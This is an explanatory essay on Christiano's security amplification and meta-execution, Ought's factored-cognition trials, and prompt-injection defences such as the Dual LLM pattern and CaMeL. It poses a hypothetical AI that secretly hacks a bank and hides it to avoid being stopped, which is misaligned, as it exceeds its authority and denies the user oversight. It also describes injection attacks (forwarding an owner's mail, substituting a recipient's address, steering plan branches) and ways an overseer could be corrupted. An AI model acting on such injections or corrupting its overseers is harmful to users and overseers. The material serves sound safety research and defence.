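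How much harder each round makes the group to attack depends on how much simpler the pieces are than the query. Complexity is measured on a logarithmic scale, so each added bit doubles the length of a random search. If the pieces are always at least five bits simpler, each round makes the search at least 32 times longer. If they are only a hundredth of a bit simpler, it may take a hundred rounds to double the search.

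### A measure of complexity

Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a query at random. He first chooses at random among all the ways of picking queries that aren't actively evil. One way might be to type random characters, and another to ask about an event in his life. Half the time, he generates a random query and then takes one of the subqueries that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, the complexity of Q is

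k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A query that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion draws has about 30.

An attacker rarely needs one particular query. Suppose there are a thousand attacks, each of which comes up once in a billion draws. Each has a complexity of 30 bits, but a random search will hit one of them about once in a million draws. Christiano therefore also defines the complexity of a distribution η over queries, as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all Q. The uniform distribution over the thousand attacks has a complexity of 20 bits, which corresponds to the million or so draws the search takes. He adds that it may be more useful to take the lowest complexity of any distribution within a small total variation distance of η.

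### Why each piece must leave out five bits

A subquery can be simpler than the query it came from because many different queries lead to it. For example, the question "When did [a] happen?" might come up in working out whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu.

Suppose every query has N subqueries. Half of Christiano's draws start with some query and take one of its subqueries at random. If queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on all lead to the subquery Q′, then

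µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / (2N).

The subquery Q′ is simpler than the original query Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The bound guarantees this if Q has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the queries that lead to Q′. For the guarantee to hold with N = 16 subqueries, someone who saw only the subquery must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which query it came from. The subquery must therefore leave out about five bits of information about the query, since 2⁵ = 32.

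The bound guarantees that a subquery is simpler than the original query only if the subquery leaves out more than five bits of the query's information. If a thousand equally likely queries lead to the same subquery, it leaves out about ten bits, so the bound guarantees that it is about five bits simpler than they are. If only ten queries lead to it, it leaves out about 3.3 bits, and the bound allows it to be more complex than any of them.

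The bound is often too pessimistic, because a really simple subquery will also arise in other ways. But it suggests that splitting could fail when a subquery repeats a distinctive phrase from the attacker's message. The phrase identifies that message almost uniquely, so the subquery may be no simpler than the message. Pointers help avoid such repetition.

### Doubts about the measure

Christiano wrote that there was "no way that this is the right definition". He thought a better one would need a way of splitting queries that makes the network of questions and subquestions a small-set expander. Roughly, this means that any small set of subquestions connects to a much wider variety of questions, so no attacker can pick out a small part of the network where the subquestions reveal the original question. He invited others to work on the analysis and expected to return to it himself.

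Another difficulty is that µ depends on how the group splits queries, because half of the draws from µ are subqueries. A subquery that comes up very often therefore counts as simple even if it is harmful. This means low complexity is no evidence of safety, so the second premise needs its own support.

Complexity also measures how rarely a benign process would stumble on an attack, but a determined attacker doesn't search at random. This makes it a better guide to accidental attacks, such as when a large search turns up a plan that happens to fool the judge. Picking the best of ten billion plans applies about 33 bits of selection. If the plans come from something like µ, and all the attacks on the judge have a combined complexity of 60 bits, the chance that the search includes an attack is roughly one in a hundred million.

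### Are the simplest queries safe?

Christiano estimates how complex the simplest attack on a person is by considering a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who has heard about all the known dangers. Someone who makes up a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guesses that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random draws. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries.

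He concluded that a team could easily test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. He said he would be surprised if they contained one that worked on a careful overseer, and if they did, he thought the team could probably strengthen the overseer. Going by intuition rather than a search, he felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries (27 bits) and fairly unsafe relying on 10³⁰ (100 bits), and he didn't know where between them attacks would start to appear.

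Even if a test of 100 million random queries finds no attacks, the true rate could still be about three per 100 million, so a group that draws a billion similar queries during its work could run into about thirty. If the overseer may read only inputs from a fixed list, the designers can avoid this problem by checking every item.

Searching ordinary queries also gives little evidence about extraordinary ones. In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, a commenter objected that alignment depends most on extreme situations, which are the hardest to test, so even the first round of amplification might fail to preserve alignment in them. Christiano replied that he mainly needs the agent to stay corrigible in such situations. He thought corrigibility was probably easy enough to learn, though far from certain to be, and he was less confident that training could prevent catastrophic failures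 on unfamiliar inputs.

### An overseer who reads a few words at a time

William Saunders uses the term "low-bandwidth overseer" for an overseer who may look only at inputs from a small, finite set. The restriction applies to the original query and the answers to subqueries, but not to what the overseer passes on by pointer. Saunders estimated how much such an overseer could read at once.

| Kind of input | If the set has 10⁸ inputs | If the set has 10³⁰ inputs |
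|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any greyscale picture with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

If the set is small enough, a lookup table can replace the overseer. The designers show a person every input in the set and record each response. The table then gives the same responses as the person would, so a group of tables would be indistinguishable from a group of such people. A table with 10⁸ entries of a few hundred characters each would fit on a phone. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a large group of identical lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

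Many of Christiano's descriptions instead suggest a human overseer who has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible. This high-bandwidth overseer can use common sense, and Saunders thought some version of the scheme could be built straight away. But an attack that corrupts one copy can spread to the others. A low-bandwidth overseer is safer, but it can't rely on a person's judgement of the whole situation. People would have to work out in advance how to divide tasks safely, what exactly corrigibility requires, and even how to approach unsolved philosophical questions. As Saunders put it, the AI would no longer learn from humans how to reason, because humans would first have to make their reasoning explicit.

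He became more nervous about the plan as a result. He also warned against finding the high-bandwidth version intuitively plausible and then counting Christiano's optimism as further support, since that optimism is mainly about the low-bandwidth version. Another participant in *Prize for probable problems* worried that the high-bandwidth version looks safe enough to tempt people into using it before anyone has solved its security problem.

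Christiano asks whether the overseer remains universal, meaning that enough copies could form an arbitrarily smart group, even when each copy is a lookup table. Having only a small set of basic steps doesn't rule this out. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* gives the example of a single processor instruction that only copies data from one place to another, yet is enough to run any program, including the video game Doom. But someone has to write the processor's program, whereas the group has to work out for itself what to do.

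If the simplest queries are universal, they form what Christiano calls a core for reasoning. Such a core must exist if people are universal, because the set of all questions a person can express in a lifetime would be one. The difficulty is finding a small one. Christiano thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core that people understand explicitly, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from people.

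### Translation and other lost abilities

Wei Dai's translation example challenges the first premise, because a translator may need to read a whole sentence to use what they know.

Christiano thinks a group could still make progress on translating a sentence even if no member reads all of it. The group could first work out what the sentence means and then express that meaning in the other language. To find the meaning of a phrase, copies would ask whether it is an idiom, how its parts fit together, and how similar phrases are used in a large database.

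A reader tested this with a sentence saying that some of the undisciplined children in a class couldn't sit still for long. The sentence could mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the class had some undisciplined children, and these were restless. Christiano sketched how copies could find the first reading by dividing the sentence in two and combining the possible meanings of the halves. He admitted that finding the second would take much more work, and perhaps a very large search of the database.

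Readers raised two further problems:

- **The detour may be harder than the task.** To translate in this way, the group needs explicit knowledge of linguistics, which may be harder for a model to learn than translation. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on iterated amplification.
- **Mistakes are hard to trace.** If a customer sends back a bad translation, a neural network can adjust all its weights slightly. A group would have to find the faulty step among a huge number of steps. Another reader suggested working backwards from the correct answer and asking at each step which inputs should have been different, but nobody showed that this would work.

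Creative insight may be another such ability, as a commenter pointed out in *Prize for probable problems*. Someone can arrive at a solution after weeks of thought without knowing where it came from, so they can't tell a group how to reproduce it. Christiano agreed that this is the same problem as translation.

Christiano's answer to all these cases is that the group doesn't need every human ability, as long as it can learn to use outside sources safely. A group that knows no French can hire a translator. The translator or another source might still mislead the group, but Christiano says only that this risk is then separate from the problem of training the agent.

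### Can corrigibility survive splitting?

Wei Dai's objection is much more serious if corrigibility resembles translation. To be corrigible, a person has to form a picture of the user, guess what an ambiguous request means, and balance the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. People do much of this without being able to explain how. An overseer trained on small pieces might therefore be too literal and might not notice that a request was ambiguous. The group would then lose some of the corrigibility that the argument is supposed to preserve.

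The group could try to learn these things from people outside it, but Wei Dai argues that the same problem would arise. Showing those people large pieces of a situation could corrupt them, and the group would then learn from their corrupted judgements, while showing them only small pieces would miss what they can't put into words. He concludes that there is no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

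Christiano replied that corrigibility requires less than Wei Dai supposed. Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano regards this as a failure of competence and expects a capable agent to avoid it. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise stop it. A literal-minded overseer might make many mistakes of competence and still be corrigible, as long as the user can find and correct them.

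This reply makes corrigibility easier to preserve, but corrigibility then depends partly on competence, because the overseer must understand enough to notice when a plan would deceive the user or take away the user's control. Christiano acknowledged that Wei Dai's concerns also bear on whether the agent can be competent enough. The two disagree about how much of the necessary understanding people can express in small pieces, and neither could settle the question by argument.

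### A harmful program made of harmless steps

The third premise fails if an input can make uncorrupted copies run a program the attacker chose. Each step of the program could be about as simple as a query can be, such as replacing one symbol with another, so the designers could check every base query and find nothing wrong.

The commenter who raised this problem in *Prize for probable problems* thought that some inputs would probably get even a person to carry out an arbitrary calculation. Limiting the number of operations doesn't solve the problem, because a program can do harm within the limit.

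*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* gives some support to this worry. It argues that even a little control over the input of a system that transforms data is often enough to run any program. It adds that this helps attackers because many weaknesses are hard to exploit blindly, whereas a hidden program can examine its surroundings, calculate what to do and succeed every time. Designers can build languages that exclude arbitrary programs, which also makes it easier to prove that a program will finish or stay within its resources. But it isn't clear how a group meant to be universal could work under such a restriction.

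If groups at every level would run the program, then the program is an obstruction in Christiano's sense, and further rounds of amplification can't make the simplest successful attack more complex than the simplest message that starts the program.

As Saunders pointed out, the lookup table shows why narrow views make such an attack harder to notice. A person who had replaced ten thousand symbols might begin to wonder what they were for, but a table responds to the ten-thousandth symbol just as it did to the first. Other copies could monitor the process, but they too would see it in small pieces. They would also face a mathematical limit, because no procedure can tell what every possible program will do. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* gives this as the reason a perfect antivirus program is impossible.

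### Well-behaved members of a badly behaved group

A group can go wrong without being attacked. Christiano's example was a group that asks what the user wants and then which behaviour would be best by those values. In a later exchange, he said that the second question is a bad one even if the group has a very good model of the user. A system that simply does what is best by its estimate of the user's values has no reason to check that estimate. Christiano would instead ask, "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?", which lets the group consider that the guess may be wrong and that it might be better to ask the user first.

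Christiano thought copies could apply this caution at every step but wasn't sure. The example also shows that a safe split can differ only slightly from a dangerous one. Readers misunderstood his original description of the example, and the people writing a group's instructions could presumably make similar mistakes. One reader compared meta-execution to programming, where a mistake in dividing a task can cause a fault even if every part works correctly.

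The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an exchange in which Yudkowsky argues more generally that good members don't guarantee a good group. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. In Yudkowsky's view, the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. But the person would have no way to make the room order the food the person likes. Similarly, if a group understands something that none of its members do, their good intentions can't influence how the group uses that understanding.

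Yudkowsky asked how this could fail to happen in any group powerful enough to matter. He considered copies that each work for a single day, know only arithmetic at the start, and can learn algebra by the evening. He didn't see how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus, while understanding what they were doing. If the group instead searched for whatever its members approved of most, he expected the search to find ways of manipulating them.

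Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and that this would put the plan "back to square one". He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts without that kind of optimisation. He proposed finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results, and running the experiment.

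Yudkowsky's argument doesn't prove that such groups must go wrong. A company can build an aeroplane that no employee fully understands, and the engineers' concern for safety still affects the result, because each knows what their part is for and can report a problem. Low-bandwidth oversight weakens this protection, since a copy that reads ten words at a time may not know what its part is for.

### Why meta-execution can't work on its own

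In his 2019 note on the security proposal, Christiano didn't say why meta-execution can't work on its own. The closest he comes to an explanation is a 2018 remark in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*. He wrote that an earlier comment by one of the participants had changed his thinking about security amplification. It had ruled out some lines of argument and forced him to lower his overall goals. He believed the scheme survived "in a slightly different form", but he didn't explain there what the comment had argued or what the new form was.

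The objections about arbitrary programs and lost abilities would both fit what Christiano wrote. He gave prizes for both, and the contest's opening post had already listed the possibility that some important parts of thinking are too large to learn safely from a person but can't be safely divided. He added that security amplification might be impossible if this is true. According to Saunders, Christiano also saw a possible alternative, in which the overseer reads large inputs and training methods improve the distilled model's worst-case behaviour. The overseer would still be open to attack, but the model trained on its judgements might not be.

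## What has been found when no part of a system reads the whole input?

In trials with people, groups whose members each saw a small part of a problem could do some of the work, but slowly and unreliably. Language-model agents have had more success with a simpler design, in which the model that chooses the actions never reads text from outsiders. The design stops nearly all the attacks in published tests, but it can also keep the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks.

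### Trials with people

Christiano thought experiments could settle many of the doubts about meta-execution before powerful AI exists, because people can act as the copies. He had already spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in dwimmer, a project on automating programming. This made him significantly more optimistic about the claims in his security proposal, though he was ambivalent about whether the method was a practical way to automate programming in the short term. The proposal includes no measurements from these trials.

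Ought, a research nonprofit with Christiano among its donors, ran larger experiments on factored cognition, its term for solving a hard problem by dividing it into small tasks that people can do without knowing about the rest. In late 2018, Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant saw one small piece of the work at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or split it into subquestions for others.

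A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but added that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

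Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested a related point with software that recorded people's answers and reused them. He used the lambda calculus, a simple notation that can express any computer program. After a person had worked through two small expressions, the software could use the recorded answers to evaluate every other expression automatically, including ones that loop forever. This supports Christiano's view that a finite set of simple responses can be universal. It also supports the objection that people giving such responses could run a program an attacker chose.

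### Ten minutes each

Another Ought experiment, Relay, limited each person's time instead of how much they could see. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteers worked on programming puzzles that would take one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each volunteer had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone new.

The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of an error in a single line of code that no player found in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading the ten pages of notes they had been handed. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

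These results are weak evidence against factored cognition. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One person working alone might not have solved many of the puzzles in that time either. Most players were new to the format, and some might have been unable to solve the puzzles under any conditions. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient when they work in relay.

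### A judge who can't read the review

In March 2019 Ought switched from dividing up the work to dividing up the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge has to decide what a music reviewer thinks of an album but may read at most 650 characters. Two experts who have read the whole review offer different answers. One is honest and the other tries to trick the judge. The judge may ask them up to six questions, and whenever the experts answer a question differently, a new judge decides between those two answers in the same way. Software guarantees that quotations from the review are accurate.

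This was closer to Christiano's concern, because it included an adversary. Ought had not shown that honest answers won reliably. One game ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and had no result. Participants didn't develop good strategies just by playing, so Ought's staff decided to design strategies themselves. Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask what procedure to use for choosing between the answers and then follow that procedure, which resembles the first question in meta-execution. Ought thought none of the strategies it had seen was sufficient on its own.

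People also made avoidable mistakes, and a single mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought therefore began giving the same subtask to several people and combining their answers. In Christiano's terms, Ought needed reliability amplification for its division of labour to work.

### Evaluating an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tested a simpler version with fixed arguments. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert built an argument for the claim from quotations, and in some versions added intermediate claims between the quotations and the conclusion. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

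| What the judges evaluated | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 2 | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 11 | 36% | 65% |
| Each step of a longer argument | 10 of 11 | 42% | 69% |

The longer arguments look best, but Ought said its results don't show whether they differ significantly from the shorter ones. It had also chosen the cut-offs for each row after seeing the data. With another reasonable choice, the median judgement and a threshold of 75%, accuracy on the longer arguments was only 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought called the method brittle, mainly because judges disagreed so much about the same step.

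One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which seems convincing, but the rest of the review shows that they are immature adults. No short quotation could correct this impression, because the evidence was scattered through the review. Judges also tended not to notice when a step lacked a crucial piece of evidence.

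Ought's experiment bears on Christiano's hope that people will be harder to fool with a convincing but wrong argument if they evaluate it in parts. The judges caught some bad steps, but in cases like the one about the activists, dividing the text hid the evidence that would have exposed the error. The experiment didn't compare these judges with others who read the whole argument, so it can't show whether dividing the text made them harder or easier to fool.

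Long arguments also need very reliable judges. If judges independently accept each sound step 90% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes 66% of the time and one with 50 passes about 0.5% of the time. Lowering the threshold would accept more sound arguments but also let more bad ones through. Ought hoped to extend the method to much longer texts, but it ended these experiments in late 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

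### Two models and a controller

Designers of language-model agents arrived at a similar division because of prompt injection, in which an outsider writes instructions in an email or web page and an agent that reads them may obey. For example, someone could send an email telling an assistant to forward all of its owner's mail.

The software developer Simon Willison proposed a defence with two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gives the planning model access to tools, such as sending email, but never shows it any outside text. A second, "quarantined" model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

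1. The planning model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches it but shows the planning model only the name $VAR1.
3. The planning model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the reading model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The planning model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

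The planning model reads neither the email nor the summary, because an injection could make the reading model write new malicious instructions into the summary. Willison allows one exception, for when the reading model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planning model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake could let outside text reach the planning model. A corrupted reading model could also put a message in the summary that tricks the user into pasting private data into an attacker's website.

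### How CaMeL fixes the plan and labels the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, identifies a more basic gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address. The planning model correctly decides to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the reading model has to extract the address from the notes, and an injection in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

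Their system, CaMeL, adds protection for the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before anything reads the outside text. In the example, the program would get the notes, call the reading model to extract an address and a document name, fetch the document, and send it. The reading model's answer must match a specified type, such as an email address.

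A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Anything extracted from the notes is also labeled untrusted. Labels can also record who is allowed to read the data. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against policies. A policy might always allow reading email but allow sending it only to a trusted address. If Bob's address isn't on the trusted list, the system asks the user.

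CaMeL's interpreter, rather than either of its language models, enforces the security policies, so an attacker can't override them with a prompt. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who constantly have to approve actions may start approving everything. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, says that the system doesn't fully solve prompt injection.

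### What the separation guarantees

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses simplified versions of these designs mathematically. In the design with two models, an injection can't add an action to the plan, but without labels, private data can still leak through an action already in the plan. For example, if the plan is to read some private notes, write a reply and send it, an injection can make the reading model copy the notes into the reply.

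Labels stop that leak by marking everything derived from the notes as private. But then the system refuses to send the reply even when nobody has attacked the system, because a harmless reply is also derived from the notes.

Labels that follow only the data also miss what a plan reveals through its choices. Suppose the plan is to send "yes" if the notes mention a merger and "no" otherwise. Neither word comes from the notes, so neither has a private label, yet the recipient learns whether the notes mention a merger. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this by labelling the choices too.

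An attacker can also exploit choices within the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only if the reading model has no control over which steps come next. If the plan is "pay the invoice if it is genuine", the attacker only needs to get the reading model to answer yes, which doesn't require changing the plan. A plan that depends on ten yes-or-no answers can take up to 1,024 paths, and a corrupted reading model can choose among them. The planning model wrote every path without seeing the attack, but some paths may be harmful when taken at the wrong time.

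Real agents often need such choices, because what they should do next depends on what they find. FIDES, a related system, lets the planning model write one line at a time and keeps the results in variables. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write and run.

### Security and its price

*SPA* (2026) measured the effect of labels separately from the effect of planning first. Its system writes a plan before reading outside text, and the researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted injections. Without labels, four attacks succeeded, at most 0.4% of attempts in any version of the system. The best version without labels completed 53.0% of the tasks when nobody attacked it. With labels, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 29.0% of the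 tasks.

Planning first therefore provided nearly all of the measured security, and blocking the last four successful attacks reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. About 53% of the runs with labels stopped at a check, usually because the plan passed data from an untrusted source to an action that required trusted data. Many legitimate requests require this, including the request to send Bob his document.

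The benchmark may make labels look less useful than they are. A fixed plan blocks attacks that try to add an action, even without labels. A test with more attacks on the data, such as changing Bob's address, would probably show a larger benefit from labels. A low attack rate also means less when the completion rate is low, since an agent that stops early is safe partly because it does nothing.

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *AgentSys* (2026) compared CaMeL with other defences on the same benchmark. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29.97% of tasks when there was no attack. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, completed 59.85% and let 35.22% of attacks through. CaMeL also used 6.09 million tokens, the most of any defence tested. *AgentSys* proposes a rival defence, which performed best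 in its own test, so its figures for CaMeL need independent confirmation.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) attributes part of the additional work in FIDES to the separation itself, which requires handling variables and making separate calls to the reading model. The system can cache most of the text it sends to its models, which reduces the price and the delay. A designer can also save money by using a small reading model, since extracting an address is easier than writing a plan. That model could run on the user's own computer, so the company providing the planning model would never see the user's emails.

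### Where the resemblance to meta-execution ends

The planning model works much like the first copy in meta-execution. Both receive references instead of content, and questions with a few fixed answers let some information reach them safely. The agent tests support Christiano's general idea that an attacker has a harder job when they can't address the decision-maker directly.

They support it under much stricter conditions than he proposed. Copies in meta-execution may open any pointer, whereas CaMeL's planning model cannot open a variable. CaMeL's restriction gives stronger protection, but a copy that can read a little of the text can also change its plan if it finds something unexpected.

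The larger difference is that Christiano wanted to divide the attacker's text so finely that no reader would be corrupted, while CaMeL's reading model may see a whole document. CaMeL is designed on the assumption that an injection can take control of this model. It limits what the model can do afterwards, but it doesn't make the model's reports more accurate. If a user asks which of three suppliers is cheapest, one supplier can plant an instruction that makes the reading model name the wrong one. The interpreter will label that answer as untrusted, but it can't detect that the answer is false.

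A designer could divide each document among several reading models, as meta-execution would, but those models might then miss evidence scattered across the document, as Ought's judges did. Adding more planning models wouldn't help, because some model still has to read the suppliers' offers, and that model would be as easy to mislead as before. Security amplification requires judgement itself to become harder to corrupt with each round, and none of these trials tested more than one round.
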